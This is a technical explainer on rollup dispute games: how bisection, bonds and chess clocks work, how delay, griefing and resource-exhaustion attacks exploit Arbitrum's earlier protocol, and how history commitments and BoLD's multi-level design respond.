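# Delay, griefing and resource-exhaustion attacks on dispute games

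## How dispute games work and what an attacker can exhaust

A dispute game is an interactive protocol for settling disagreements about the result of a long computation. Parties with conflicting answers take turns making moves until a referee that lacks the computing power to repeat the whole computation can decide between them by checking one small step. The method works as long as somebody who knows the right answer keeps replying. An attacker with a wrong answer can still delay the game, run up other people's costs, or keep the honest side so busy that it runs out of money and stops replying.

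Dispute games predate their main use in blockchains. In Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a weak client hands a computation to several untrusted servers. The client, which today is usually a blockchain, gets the correct answer if even one server is honest, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length.

### Why the computation happens elsewhere

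Most of these games run on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers keep in sync by each executing every transaction. Computation there is slow and expensive. A rollup executes transactions on other machines, then posts the transaction data and a claim about the result to Ethereum, its base layer. *Optimistic Rollups*, a guide on ethereum.org, puts the gain in capacity at 10 to 100 times. In an optimistic rollup, the base layer accepts the claim without checking it unless someone objects within a set time. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) puts the value in the three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, at over $30 billion in February 2025.

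About once an hour, a participant posts a new claim on Arbitrum's main chain. Because the transaction data is public, anyone can rerun the transactions and compare the result with the claim. A party that gets a different result posts a rival claim, which starts the game. The referee is a smart contract, a program that runs on Ethereum itself.

Many people may take part in a dispute game, but *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) reduces them to two players for analysis. The defender represents all honest parties and the attacker all dishonest ones, who may coordinate perfectly. An attacker can use as many identities as it can pay for. Each such identity or claim is a Sybil, and a game open to anyone has to handle a great many of them.

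### A dispute over sixteen steps

The parties argue about states. A state is everything in the computer's memory at one moment, which is too large to post, so they post its hash. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string, so a posted hash commits its author to one state. To build a Merkle tree over many items, a party hashes each item, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. Anyone who holds the root can check that an item belongs to the tree using a few neighbouring hashes, four for a tree of 16 items. This lets a party show the referee one memory cell without posting the rest.

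Suppose a computation takes 16 steps to get from state S0, which everyone accepts, to state S16. The attacker performs the first ten steps correctly, falsifies the eleventh and continues from the false result, so its hashes are correct up to S10 and wrong from S11 onward. It posts its hash of S16. The defender has run the computation correctly and has a different hash, so it objects.

The parties then bisect the disputed stretch. The attacker must post its hash for the midpoint, and the defender must choose which half to contest.

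| Round | Disputed stretch | Attacker posts hash of | Defender's own hash | Defender contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S0 to S16 | S8 | same | S8 to S16 |
| 2 | S8 to S16 | S12 | different | S8 to S12 |
| 3 | S8 to S12 | S10 | same | S10 to S12 |
| 4 | S10 to S12 | S11 | different | S10 to S11 |

Both sides now accept S10 and dispute S11, so only the eleventh step remains to be checked. The attacker must submit a one-step proof containing the parts of S10 that this step reads and the Merkle hashes that link them to the agreed hash of S10. The contract executes the step, gets the true S11, and rejects the claim.

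The attacker would still have lost after posting a different false hash for a midpoint. The disputed stretch always starts at a state both sides accept and ends at one they dispute, and whatever the attacker posts for the midpoint, one of the two halves has the same property. The defender picks that half. If a dishonest challenger instead attacks a correct claim, every half the challenger can choose is correct, so the final step passes the check.

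Doubling the computation adds only one round. A computation of 2^55 steps, roughly 36 quadrillion, takes 55 rounds, compared with four for the 16-step dispute. Designers can reduce the number of rounds by making each move larger. Alvarez and colleagues explain that a party that posts k − 1 evenly spaced hashes shrinks the disputed stretch by a factor of k each time. With k = 4, the 16-step dispute takes two rounds.

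### Gas, bonds and clocks

Each move is a transaction on the base layer. On Ethereum, the sender pays a fee in ether (ETH), the chain's currency, even if the transaction fails. The fee is the amount of gas used, a measure of computational effort, multiplied by the current price per unit of gas. In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Shoup estimates that one bisection in a simplified version of BoLD, Arbitrum's current dispute game, uses 500,000 gas. He estimates that 26 bisections and a closing proof use about 13.3 million gas, or 1.3 ETH at his assumed price. The price can change quickly during a dispute. According to the ethereum.org guide *Gas and fees*, the compulsory part of the price rises by up to 12.5% after each full block, so six full blocks in a row, which take little more than a minute, can double it.

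A bond is money that a party locks in the contract when making a claim or move, and forfeits if that claim or move proves wrong. The forfeit punishes lying and gives the contract money to repay the winner. Bonds also make Sybil attacks cost more, since each false claim needs its own bond. For its main chain, Arbitrum recommends a bond of 3,600 ETH for a top-level claim. The claimant can withdraw the bond once the contract confirms the claim.

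Dispute games also need deadlines, because otherwise a losing party could simply stop moving. Failing to move must eventually count against it. The time allowed is the challenge period, which is about a week on Ethereum, the longest the community expects anyone could block transactions before it stepped in. Anyone may contest a new claim during this period, and once a dispute begins, each party has the same amount of time for its moves.

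Most designs use a chess clock, which gives each player one time allowance for the whole match instead of a new week for every move. The allowance runs down only on that player's turn, so two players with a week each finish within two weeks. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bisection game with 21 moves per player. If each move came with a new week, an attacker who always answered at the last moment could spread its own moves over 21 weeks. Alvarez and colleagues set the minimum allowance at the longest total censorship the design must survive plus the time, typically several hours, that an honest party needs to make all its moves in normal conditions.

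### What the attacker is allowed to do

Security arguments for dispute games rest on fairly standard assumptions. The base layer eventually processes every transaction, and processes it correctly, so an attacker cannot forge the referee's decision or permanently block an honest move. At least one honest party takes part. All sides agree on the starting state and the rules of the computation, and the honest party can get the data needed to rerun it.

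Within those limits, the attacker can reorder transactions on the base layer. In *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups*, Ed Felten of Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum, assumes that the attacker wins every race to get a transaction in first. The attacker can also censor, keeping honest transactions out while its own go through. Berger and colleagues analyse one way to do this, which is to bribe the people who choose what goes into Ethereum's blocks.

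Alvarez and colleagues define both powers precisely. Time passes in rounds, for example one per Ethereum block. In each round the defender submits its moves, and the attacker sees them before deciding which moves the chain executes and in what order. The chain must execute every honest move within a fixed number of rounds after submission. Each round the attacker censors extends this deadline by one round for all waiting moves. The attacker has a censorship budget of at most C_max rounds over the whole dispute. It can use these rounds consecutively or spread them out, but any it uses to delay an early move are no longer available to delay a later one.

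### What runs out

Taking part in a dispute game uses three resources: gas, computing power, and money locked in bonds. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) assumes an exchange rate between them and treats them as one budget. This simplifies the arithmetic but can hide a weak point. An earlier essay, *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* (Coutinho, 2024), keeps them separate, partly because someone who produces Ethereum blocks, or has a friend who does, can insert transactions without paying the usual fees.

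Of the three resources, computing power gives the attacker the largest advantage. The defender has to run the real computation to know the right hashes, while the attacker can simply make its hashes up. Even if the bond covers the defender's gas, the defender may not have enough computers to respond if many false claims arrive in the same week.

### What the attacker is after

A delay attack postpones the result without changing it. In Felten's terms, it threatens the protocol's liveness but not its safety. It differs from an ordinary denial-of-service attack because moves keep arriving, though they do not lead to a confirmed result. Everyone waiting to withdraw money from the rollup has to wait longer.

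Griefing means accepting a loss in order to impose losses on others. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, measured it with a griefing factor, which *Discouragement Attacks* defines as N when an attacker can sacrifice $1 to make other participants lose $N. The harm in a dispute may be gas, computing bills, idle capital or lost time. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* lists stalling an Arbitrum dispute among its "delay griefs". The attacker's motive can lie entirely outside the game, and some people will accept a small loss just to annoy others. An auditor has to check how a ratio is defined before interpreting it. Buterin's factor divides the victim's loss by the attacker's, so a small number is better for the defender. A large number is better in the resource ratio common in work on dispute games, which divides what the attacker must spend by what the defender must spend to answer.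 Shoup calls a ratio of this second kind a "griefing ratio", which is easy to confuse with Buterin's griefing factor.

In an exhaustion attack, the attacker tries to make a false claim win by repeatedly making moves that the defender must answer, until the defender can no longer pay to respond. The three aims overlap in practice, since a long delay costs the defender money and may eventually drive it out, but they require different defences. An attacker who only wants delay expects to lose the bond, so a bond larger than the delay is worth to them should deter them. An attacker attempting exhaustion expects to get back at least the bond on the winning claim, plus whatever the false result allows them to steal.

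A successful attacker can take most of the money in the rollup, while a successful defender, as Coutinho points out, gets none of it. He concludes that a designer must assume the attacker has far more to spend than the defender, possibly because several attackers have pooled their funds through a contract.

### Why repayment afterwards may come too late

Most designs are meant to reimburse the honest side in full from forfeited bonds, but this works only if the defender can keep going until the end. Suppose a game runs all disputes at once, and answering one false claim costs 1.3 ETH in gas, as in Shoup's estimate. An attacker posts 100 false claims, so a full defence costs 130 ETH. If the defender has 100 ETH left after posting its own bond, it runs out during the 77th dispute. Its clock then expires in the disputes it cannot answer, and a false claim wins by default.

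The contract has no other way to determine who was right, so it treats the defender's correct claim as false and confiscates the bond. The 100 ETH already spent on gas is also lost. Shoup's guarantee is that the defender wins and recovers all its costs "unless the adversary can exhaust the resources available to the defender". The defender needs cash during the dispute, and a right to repayment helps only if someone will lend against it within days.

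The timing of repayment therefore affects security. After a dispute on Arbitrum, defenders recover their gas costs and the smaller bonds they posted during it through the Arbitrum Foundation, according to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), a dispute protocol for the Bitcoin blockchain, works in rounds and pays the rewards from each round before the next one opens, so that money covers the next round's bonds and fees. The number of simultaneous disputes can roughly double each round while the bonds the honest party must fund itself stay constant.

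### How much "one honest party" has to be able to spend

Arbitrum's guarantee that the chain stays correct holds if the honest parties "have access to enough resources", according to its page on the economics of disputes. Descriptions of rollups often leave out this condition and say that a single honest participant is enough, as *Optimistic Rollups* and Arbitrum's overview do. Donno (2024), in *Fraud proofs war*, a talk comparing the Arbitrum, Cartesi and Optimism systems, says that exhaustion attacks make the matter much more complex.

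How much money a defender needs depends on the design of the dispute game. If the attacker must spend ten times as much as the defender, a defender facing an attacker willing to spend $1 billion needs $100 million. Coutinho uses this example to argue that a ratio of ten is far too low for a large rollup. A volunteer with a laptop and a few thousand dollars would lose that dispute despite being honest. In other designs, the defender's cost grows much more slowly than the attacker's, and the same volunteer might be able to win.

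Nehab and colleagues define "one honest player" as a unit of resources rather than a person. Out of N units in play, M must go to defending the correct claim. If a protocol needs M to be a fixed fraction of N, it can keep both small by limiting who may join, or it can let everyone in and require the honest side to raise more money each time the attacker does.

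## Checking for delay attacks when challenges are heard one at a time

In some dispute games, a party that posts a bond on a claim must defend that claim itself. If two parties back conflicting claims, the contract puts them in a one-on-one bisection match, and the loser forfeits its bond. Arbitrum used such a game from 2020 until February 2025. An honest party could win every match it played, but an attacker with enough bonds could delay the deciding match for months.

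Ed Felten of Offchain Labs evaluates dispute games by asking whether a single honest party can force a result, how long an attacker can delay it, and how each side's costs grow with the attack. Arbitrum's first design, published in 2018, fails the first test. It handled one claim at a time, and if a claim lost any challenge, the contract rejected it and returned to the previous state. An attacker could block all progress by posting false claims one after another, for as long as it could pay for the lost bonds.

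### The rules of the earlier Arbitrum protocol

The 2020 version allowed rival claims to coexist. After someone posted a claim, others had one challenge period to post rivals. More backers could join any claim during the challenge period after it was posted, each with their own bond. Two backers of rival claims could start a match if neither was already in one. The loser dropped out, a claim failed when it had no backers left, and the contract confirmed the last remaining claim.

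Each player started every match with a chess clock holding a full challenge period. Many matches could run at once, but each party played only one at a time. Alvarez and colleagues call this partial concurrency.

### The attack, move by move

Suppose the attacker has N identities, each with a bond. One, the liar, backs a false claim. The other N − 1, its confederates, back the true claim alongside the honest parties.

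1. During the first challenge period the liar posts the false claim and the confederates put their bonds behind the true one.
2. The attacker opens a match between the liar and a confederate before any honest party can challenge the liar. The honest parties now have nobody to fight, because the liar is busy and the confederates back the same claim as they do.
3. Both players let their clocks run almost to the end. The confederate then loses on purpose.
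4. The attacker at once opens a match between the liar and the next confederate, and repeats this until no confederates remain.
5. The liar finally has to play an honest party, and loses.

The attacker has to win the race to open each match, but a race comes only about once every two weeks, and the attacker decides when. If the rules let contracts take part as players, the attacker can end one match and open the next in a single transaction, leaving honest parties no chance to open one in between.

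Honest parties do somewhat better if the order of play is random. With M of them behind the true claim, an average of (N − 1)/(M + 1) confederates play the liar before the first honest party does. For ten attacker identities and one honest party, that is 4.5 matches, or about nine weeks. Eight honest parties reduce the average to one match. But if the attacker controls the order, extra honest parties make no difference to the delay.

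### Why N bonds buy 2N challenge periods

Let T be the challenge period. A match between two attacker identities can last almost 2T, since each player may use up its own clock, and there are N − 1 such matches. In the last match the liar uses up T, and the honest party takes up to C_max + D, the censorship budget plus the few hours it needs for its moves. With T at its minimum of C_max + D, the total is

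2T(N − 1) + T + (C_max + D) = 2TN.

With N = 10 and one-week periods, the nine staged matches take 18 weeks and the last match takes up to two, so the result arrives after about 20 weeks. If the attacker never censors anyone, the last match takes a week and a few hours, and the total is still about 19 weeks. The attacker posts ten bonds to cause this delay. A full year of delay would take 26 bonds, because the price per week of delay never rises.

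Felten estimates the delay at roughly N periods, counting one period per match. He notes that the timing rules could stretch each match to two periods, which would double the delay to roughly 2N. An auditor should use the larger number.

Most of the delay comes from starting fresh clocks for each match. Each clock allows for a week of censorship, but the attacker's budget covers only about one week in the whole dispute, so every match after the first allows another week for an attack that can happen only once.

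The attack may also cost less than N bonds. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes a leading proposal of the time in which the winner of a match receives half of the loser's bond and the other half is destroyed. Under that rule, the liar beats nine confederates and collects 4.5 bonds from its own side. If it can keep those winnings, 20 weeks of delay cost 5.5 bonds instead of ten. The cost of an attack therefore depends on where the forfeited bonds go, as well as on the bond size and the number of identities.

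### How to lose with the right answer

The attack depends on a confederate backing the correct claim and losing. The confederate can lose by letting its clock expire or by playing badly, and the contract cannot distinguish a loss caused by bad play from one caused by an incorrect claim.

In the sixteen-step dispute from the previous section, the false claim is correct up to S10 and wrong from S11 onward. The liar posts its hash of S8, which is correct. An honest challenger would contest S8 to S16, but the confederate contests S0 to S8 and keeps choosing the earlier half until only the first step is left. The liar computed that step correctly, so its one-step proof passes and the confederate loses.

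The same works with the roles reversed. A confederate that has to defend the true final state can post a false hash for a midpoint. The liar contests the half that ends there, and the confederate cannot prove the step to which the bisection leads. Its only commitment was to the final state, and nothing in the rules ties its midpoints to a correct run of the computation. (Later designs remove this freedom by making each claim fix all the intermediate states in advance.)

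An honest party therefore cannot rely on other people's bonds to protect the true claim. Suppose it sees nine backers there and decides to save its money. If all nine are working with the attacker, they lose one after another, the true claim runs out of backers, and the contract confirms the false one, which turns the delay attack into a theft. Cartesi's *Permissionless Refereed Tournament*, an introduction to a rival project's later design, describes this way of eliminating an honest claim. Since honest parties cannot reliably recognise one another, each must post its own bond before the deadline for joining the claim.

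Deliberate losing also undermines knockout tournaments, which are meant to make the attacker's identities eliminate each other. An honest party would then play only about log N matches. But parties that agree on the final state have no dispute to settle, so the organiser must either let one represent the others or merge them into a team. A representative who is colluding with the attacker can lose on purpose for everyone it represents. Nehab and Teixeira examine the team option. Members of a team can disagree about intermediate states, so the team needs disputes of its own. In the worst case, a colluding group can force an honest member to prove every step of the computation, so the dispute process saves the referee no work.

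### Running every match at once

If queueing causes the delay, the natural fix is to remove the queue, which Alvarez and colleagues call full concurrency. Every honest party challenges every liar immediately, and all the matches end within two challenge periods, however many there are.

The number of matches is the problem. M honest parties facing N dishonest ones who back false claims still post M bonds, but they now play M × N matches. The table gives the results for five honest parties, ten dishonest ones and one-week periods.

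| | One match per party at a time | All matches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds from honest parties | M = 5 | M = 5 |
| Matches honest parties may have to play | N = 10 | M × N = 50 |
| Longest delay | 2N periods, 20 weeks | 2 periods, 2 weeks |

Shoup's estimate of 1.3 ETH for a simplified BoLD dispute gives a sense of scale, although it is for a different game. At that price, 50 matches would cost the honest side 65 ETH, and facing a hundred dishonest parties instead of ten would cost it 650 ETH within the same two weeks. Additional honest parties also raise the cost. A sixth would have to play all ten dishonest parties too, and those matches add nothing if the other five are honest. It cannot safely stay out, because it cannot check whether they are.

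Repaying honest parties for their gas also gets harder. Each liar forfeits one bond but loses to five honest parties, so the bond must cover five sets of gas costs, or 6.5 ETH in this example. A designer who fixes the bond in advance does not know how many honest parties will share it. The contract could require a separate bond for every match, so that each loser repays the winner of that match. But the honest side would then need 50 match bonds at once, which would make its funds easier for an attacker to exhaust.

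*BATTLE for Bitcoin* compromises by doubling the number of disputes each round. Starting with a single dispute, it gets through ten challengers in four rounds, instead of the ten rounds needed to hear them one at a time.

### The same choice in Canetti, Riva and Rothblum

Both arrangements go back to *Refereed delegation of computation*, which proposes a sequential scheme and a parallel one for disputes among more than two parties. In the parallel scheme, as Nehab and colleagues describe it, every player plays separate, simultaneous matches against all players with incompatible claims. This is full concurrency, and the honest party's costs again have no upper limit.

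Unlike in Arbitrum's scheme, all remaining parties in the sequential scheme take part in every round, so nobody can lock the honest party out. The referee searches for a step before which everyone agrees and after which at least two parties differ, checks each party's version of that step, and removes those who fail. One round can remove many liars if they all make the same mistake, so an attacker will give each identity a different first mistake. Ten liars who first go wrong at ten different steps agree with the honest party until the search reaches their own step, so the referee removes them one per round.

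According to Nehab and Teixeira, the honest party's computation in this scheme is on the order of p(t + ks log t), where p is the number of parties, t the number of steps, s the memory used and k the size of a hash. The term in parentheses is the computation for an ordinary two-party dispute, so the total is p times that.

A factor of p did not matter much in the original setting. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) addresses cloud computing, where the client hires the servers and can keep p at two or three. On an open blockchain, the attacker chooses p. Cartesi researchers replying to Felten concluded that, in a permissionless version, an attacker with x funds can make honest parties spend x and can delay the result by an amount proportional to x.

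### Permission lists and what they cost

*Delay Attacks on Rollups*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, explains the difficulty with the most obvious remedy, raising the bond. With no bond, anyone can take part and anyone can delay the result forever, while a very high bond makes delay expensive but shuts most people out. Arbitrum also had a rule that raised the bond exponentially when the chain was slow to confirm results. Felten defended it, arguing that honest parties tend to post early and attackers late. But in the attack above, every confederate has to post within the first challenge period, before the increase begins, so the rule makes a second attack more expensive but not the first.

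Arbitrum allowed only validators on a list to post claims and take part in challenges. According to Alvarez and colleagues, the list had more than ten parties with known reputations. The Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP*, the proposal to replace the old protocol with BoLD, gives delay attacks as the reason for the list.

Limiting validators to a list caps N at the number of corrupt members but does not prevent the attack. Three corrupt members could still delay a disputed claim for about six weeks. In its guidance for other chains, Arbitrum warns that a malicious actor can delay a chain on the old protocol indefinitely, and considers this a risk even when every validator is on a list.

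Restricting who can validate weakens the security guarantee, which now depends on at least one honest party on the list. An outsider who spotted a false claim could raise an alarm but could not contest it. If the listed validators collude, fail or lose control of their keys, users have to hope that some other authority steps in. Joining the list is also political. Adding the infrastructure company Infura to the list for Nova, Arbitrum's smaller chain, took an on-chain governance vote.

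Arbitrum described its list of approved validators as temporary from the beginning, but the list lasted until BoLD put a fixed limit on the length of a dispute. The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025) reported the launch on Arbitrum One, the main chain, and on Nova. Only Arbitrum One dropped its list. Nova held about $46 million at the time of the proposal, against about $17 billion on Arbitrum One. The Arbitrum Foundation argued that bonds high enough to deter delay would be disproportionate for such a small chain, and that lower ones would make delay cheap. Arbitrum still advises other chains that adopt BoLD to keep their lists, partly because attackers could exhaust the defenders' resources.

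### Signs of the flaw

In a contract or specification, the following features deserve suspicion:

- The contract records a current match for each address and refuses to start another until that match ends.
- A player can post any midpoint hash it likes, without proving that it belongs to the claim the player is defending.
- Both clocks return to their full length when a new match starts.
- Whoever gets a transaction in first decides who plays whom.
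- A claim survives only while somebody who has not lost a match still has a bond on it, so the instructions tell every honest validator to post its own.

The delay attack needs the one-match limit, the freedom to lose on purpose and fresh clocks together, and control over the pairings makes it reliable. If all matches start at the same time, for example, fresh clocks don't lengthen the timetable. If the one-match limit is missing but the other features are present, the auditor should look for exhaustion attacks instead.

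A small experiment will usually show whether an attacker can extend the delay by adding identities. The designer can deploy the game on a test network with ten-minute clocks and one honest party whose transactions always arrive last, then run the attack with two, three and four identities. If each new identity adds about 20 minutes, only the attacker's budget limits the delay. If the time stays flat, the designer can add a second honest party and count the matches that the honest side has to play. If that count doubles, the design has replaced the queue with the M × N problem.

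## Making a claim cover the whole computation

In the delay attack on Arbitrum's earlier protocol, the attacker's accomplices could back the true result and still lose because a claim committed only to the final state. A claim can instead commit to every intermediate state before the dispute begins by using a history commitment, a single hash over the whole run. Cartesi calls this a computation hash.

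### Building the commitment

Suppose a computation takes eight steps to get from state S0 to state S8. The claimant runs it, hashes the state after each step, and uses the eight hashes as the leaves of a Merkle tree. S0 needs no leaf because everyone accepts it. In the table, [6] stands for the hash of S6, and [5–6] for the hash of [5] and [6] joined together.

| Row of the tree | Hashes |
|---|---|
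| Root | [1–8] |
| Halves | [1–4], [5–8] |
| Quarters | [1–2], [3–4], [5–6], [7–8] |
| Leaves | [1], [2], [3], [4], [5], [6], [7], [8] |

The claim is the root, [1–8], which is no longer than the hash of a single state. A rollup also needs the final state, so the claimant posts [8] with the three neighbouring hashes that link it to the root: [7], [5–6] and [1–4]. The contract checks that these four hashes combine to give the root. Without this check, someone could attach a false final state to a true history.

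All honest parties must compute the same root, or they will end up as opponents. So they need the same rules for what counts as a step and for how to fill the tree when a computation ends early. Alvarez and colleagues fill it by repeating the computation's last state until the number of steps reaches a power of two.

### Bisecting down the tree

Suppose the attacker falsifies the sixth step and continues from there. The attacker's first five leaves match the defender's and the last three do not, so the two roots differ. Each side must reveal the two hashes directly below the one in dispute. The contract hashes each pair and accepts the move only if the result equals the hash already on record.

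| Round | Hash in dispute | Hashes each side reveals | Left-hand hashes | Dispute moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1–8] | [1–4] and [5–8] | same | [5–8] |
| 2 | [5–8] | [5–6] and [7–8] | different | [5–6] |
| 3 | [5–6] | [5] and [6] | same | [6] |

In round 2 the right-hand hashes differ too, because every state after the false step is wrong. The contract goes left whenever the left-hand hashes differ, since the earliest disagreement must be there. After round 3 both sides have committed to the same S5 but to different versions of S6. A one-step proof shows which version follows from S5.

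The contract must also check that the one-step proof starts from the right state. If the attacker had falsified the fifth step, the last agreed state would be S4, which lies inside the [1–4] half that both sides accepted in round 1. The proof would then need the hashes linking [4] to [1–4]. In BoLD, every node of the dispute carries a commitment to the agreed states before it, and a one-step proof must include a Merkle path to the last of those states.

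### Why nobody can lose the true claim on purpose

At each turn, a given claim has only one valid answer, so a confederate that backs the true root can no longer post a false midpoint. To do that, it would need a different pair of hashes that gives the same result when hashed together, and nobody can feasibly find one. It also cannot steer the dispute into the wrong half, because the contract picks the half by comparing hashes.

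The confederate can still submit invalid moves or stay silent. If the contract rejects an invalid move without penalising the claim, the confederate loses a transaction fee and the claim is unaffected. An auditor should check that the contract does this for the one-step proof as well as for bisections. If only the claimant could answer, silence would defeat the claim, so the contract has to accept a valid move from anyone. As Nehab and colleagues put it, history commitments "reveal lies instead of just liars". The dispute is now between claims, regardless of who posted them.

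A commitment binds its author to a claimed computation but does not prove that the author ran it. An attacker can fill a tree of 2^30 leaves with copies of one made-up hash. All subtrees of a given size are then identical, so the attacker needs only 30 hash operations to compute the root, and it can answer every bisection correctly until the one-step proof exposes the first false step.

A claim with the right final state but a false history must also lose. Its root differs from the true claim's, so the defender must dispute it even though both claims would release the same withdrawals.

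### Cooperation without trust

The true root needs only one bond, no matter who posts it, because anyone can defend the root. If an attacker posts the true claim first, the honest parties do not have to pay for the bond. If the attacker then stops making moves, they can make the remaining moves and win the dispute on the attacker's behalf. They still have to keep watching and have enough money to step in, but they do not have to find out who the other backers are.

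When five honest parties face ten dishonest ones and all matches run at once, history commitments cut the honest side's bonds from five to one and its matches from 50 to at most ten. At Shoup's estimate of 1.3 ETH per dispute, the honest side's gas costs fall from 65 ETH to at most 13. Alvarez and colleagues note that these costs would then be proportional to the number of false claims. An attacker can still raise them by paying for more false claims, but additional honest parties no longer do.

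Because anyone can participate, an attacker can copy an honest move from the queue of pending transactions, get the copy processed first and collect the repayment for it. BoLD's designers expected this. A duplicate move changes nothing in the contract and uses much less gas, so the honest party loses a small fee and the true claim still advances.

### Who published the idea

Nehab and Teixeira published the history commitment in December 2022 and were the first to use it to let strangers defend a claim together. Parts of the idea are older. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) had two hired servers commit to a Merkle tree over an entire computation and checked their later answers against its root. *Light Clients for Lazy Blockchains* (Tas, Tse and colleagues, 2022) built a tree of the states after every transaction and bisected it to help a phone wallet decide which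 of several servers to believe.

Offchain Labs announced BoLD about seven months after Nehab and Teixeira's paper appeared. Felten and Jordan (2023), in *BOLD, Permissionless Validation for Arbitrum Chains*, called it a protocol "we invented at Offchain Labs". Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that BoLD and Cartesi's protocol both commit to execution histories, but say they "were designed independently". Nehab and colleagues write that BoLD "adopted" a similar technique after theirs. Cartesi's researchers published first, but that doesn't establish whether BoLD's designers drew on their work.

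### The price of hashing every state

A claim about the final state requires one state hash, and a dispute adds a few dozen more at the midpoints. A history commitment requires a state hash for every step, before any dispute begins. A single instruction may change only one memory cell, but updating the state hash means recomputing every hash from that cell to the root of the Merkle tree over memory. With 2^30 cells, that is about 30 hashes, each of which takes far more work than the instruction.

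Nehab and colleagues estimate that updating the state hash takes several orders of magnitude longer than running a simple step. If it takes 1,000 times as long, committing to a ten-minute computation takes almost seven days, which would use up the whole challenge period.

Practical systems therefore record the state only at intervals of many steps. Such a commitment is called sparse, and one that records the state at every step is called dense. A sparse commitment can narrow a dispute only to the stretch between two consecutive recorded states, so the parties must then commit to the states inside that stretch and bisect again. Each commitment, together with the bisection over it, is called a level.

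Alvarez and colleagues consider a computation of 2^55 steps, a plausible length for a dispute on Arbitrum. At the coarse level, the parties record 2^30 states, each 2^25 steps after the last. Thirty bisections find the first interval whose end state they dispute. They then commit to all 2^25 states within that interval, and 25 more bisections isolate the disputed step. The total is still 55 bisections, but hashing falls by a factor of more than 30 million.

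The table compares this arrangement with a dense commitment and with an even three-level split. The split is only an illustration, although BoLD also uses three levels.

| Levels | States recorded at each level | State hashes for one dispute | Honest bonds against one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^55 | 36 quadrillion | 1 |
| 2 | 2^30, then 2^25 | 1.1 billion | 2 |
| 3 | 2^19, then 2^18, then 2^18 | 1 million | 3 |

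Further false claims add more hashing if each first goes wrong in a different interval, because the defender then needs a new fine commitment for each. In the two-level example, 32 such claims double the hashing, since 32 × 2^25 = 2^30.

### How levels let the attacker back in

The coarse commitment fixes only the states at the two ends of an interval, because nobody has hashed the states between them yet. So once the dispute moves down a level, an attacker can again misrepresent the true claim.

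Suppose the coarse commitment for the eight-step computation records only S4 and S8. The attacker has falsified the sixth step, so the sides agree on S4 and dispute S8. The defender posts a finer commitment to S5, S6, S7 and S8. Under the same true coarse claim, a confederate of the attacker can post another finer commitment with a false S6 but the correct S8. The contract checks that a finer commitment ends in the state recorded by the coarse claim, so the confederate's commitment passes this check.

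If the contract allowed only one finer commitment per coarse claim, the confederate could post it first and then lose, which would defeat the true claim too. BoLD therefore accepts any number of finer commitments, and only one has to succeed to support the coarse claim. Nehab and Teixeira's protocol likewise lets the parties supporting a claim split into rival groups again at each stage.

Anyone can add a false finer commitment, so each finer commitment needs its own bond to make flooding expensive. The honest side has to post these bonds too. Suppose ten false claims each have their first error in a different interval, and the contract processes them all at once. In a one-level dispute, the honest side posts one bond. In a two-level dispute, it posts eleven, one at the top level and one in each of the ten sub-disputes. The attacker can add more false commitments inside each sub-dispute,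 and the honest side must answer those as well. Alvarez and colleagues find that in multi-level BoLD, the attacker can force honest parties to spend gas and post bonds in proportion to its own spending.

Having several levels also makes repayment harder. With a single level, once the contract has determined the winning root, any valid move below it must have been honest. With several levels, a winning coarse claim may have both true and false commitments beneath it. Alvarez and colleagues call the false ones "frenemies" because they can help the true claim win. Repayment based only on the record of the dispute might therefore return an attacker's bond and cover its gas costs. The initial version of BoLD avoids this by rerunning the computation outside the contract to identify the honest moves, so repayment is not fully automatic.

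Levels can also add delay. If each level started with fresh clocks, three levels would take three times as long as one. BoLD avoids this by carrying time credit from one level to the next. In Cartesi's earlier tournament design, a dispute between two coarse claims can start a tournament between finer claims. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims at each level could prolong a one-level tournament to four weeks and a two-level tournament to 16 weeks, even without censorship.

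### A larger final step

Levels exist because the contract can execute only a very small step. If it could check a larger one, the parties could record states less often and still have a dense commitment. A validity proof lets the contract check a larger step. It is a cryptographic proof that a computation leads to a given result, and the contract can verify it with far less work than running the computation.

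If one step covered 2^25 instructions, the 2^30 hashes in the coarse commitment above would cover every step, and the second level would be unnecessary. The machine runs at its normal speed between hashes, and building the commitment requires no validity proofs. A party proves a large step only after bisection has isolated it, and the contract checks the proof. Cartesi's newer design, Dave, works this way.

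Nehab and colleagues estimate that the same change would cut what a defender must spend in BoLD from 13.4% of what the attacker spends to 0.1%. For a 3-million-ETH attack, they put the defender's expenses at 461,539 ETH with three levels and 3,000 ETH with one, which implies a cut from 15.4%, not 13.4%. Either way, the defender's expenses would fall more than a hundredfold. These are a competitor's calculations, although they draw partly on data from Offchain Labs.

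The saving in bonds and gas requires more computing power during the dispute. Enlarging the final step reduces the hashing but makes the proof slower to produce, because proving a computation takes many orders of magnitude more work than running it. The defender's clock has to allow for that time. The contract's verdict also depends on the proof system, so a bug that let someone prove a false step would let a false claim win.

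The schedule determines how many proofs the defender needs at once. If a hundred false claims diverge at a hundred different steps and the contract handles them all together, the defender may have to produce a hundred proofs within the same few days. Nehab and colleagues warn that a single-level BoLD would need "extraordinary computational power" for this reason. Dave keeps the number small by matching each claim against only a few others at a time.

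## Hearing all claims at once: Arbitrum BoLD

BoLD replaces one-on-one matches with a single dispute that any number of claims can join. The contract measures how long each part of each claim has gone unchallenged, and the true claim wins within about two weeks no matter how many false claims the attacker posts. The name is short for Bounded Liquidity Delay and refers to the wait for money leaving Arbitrum, which becomes available on Ethereum only when the dispute ends.

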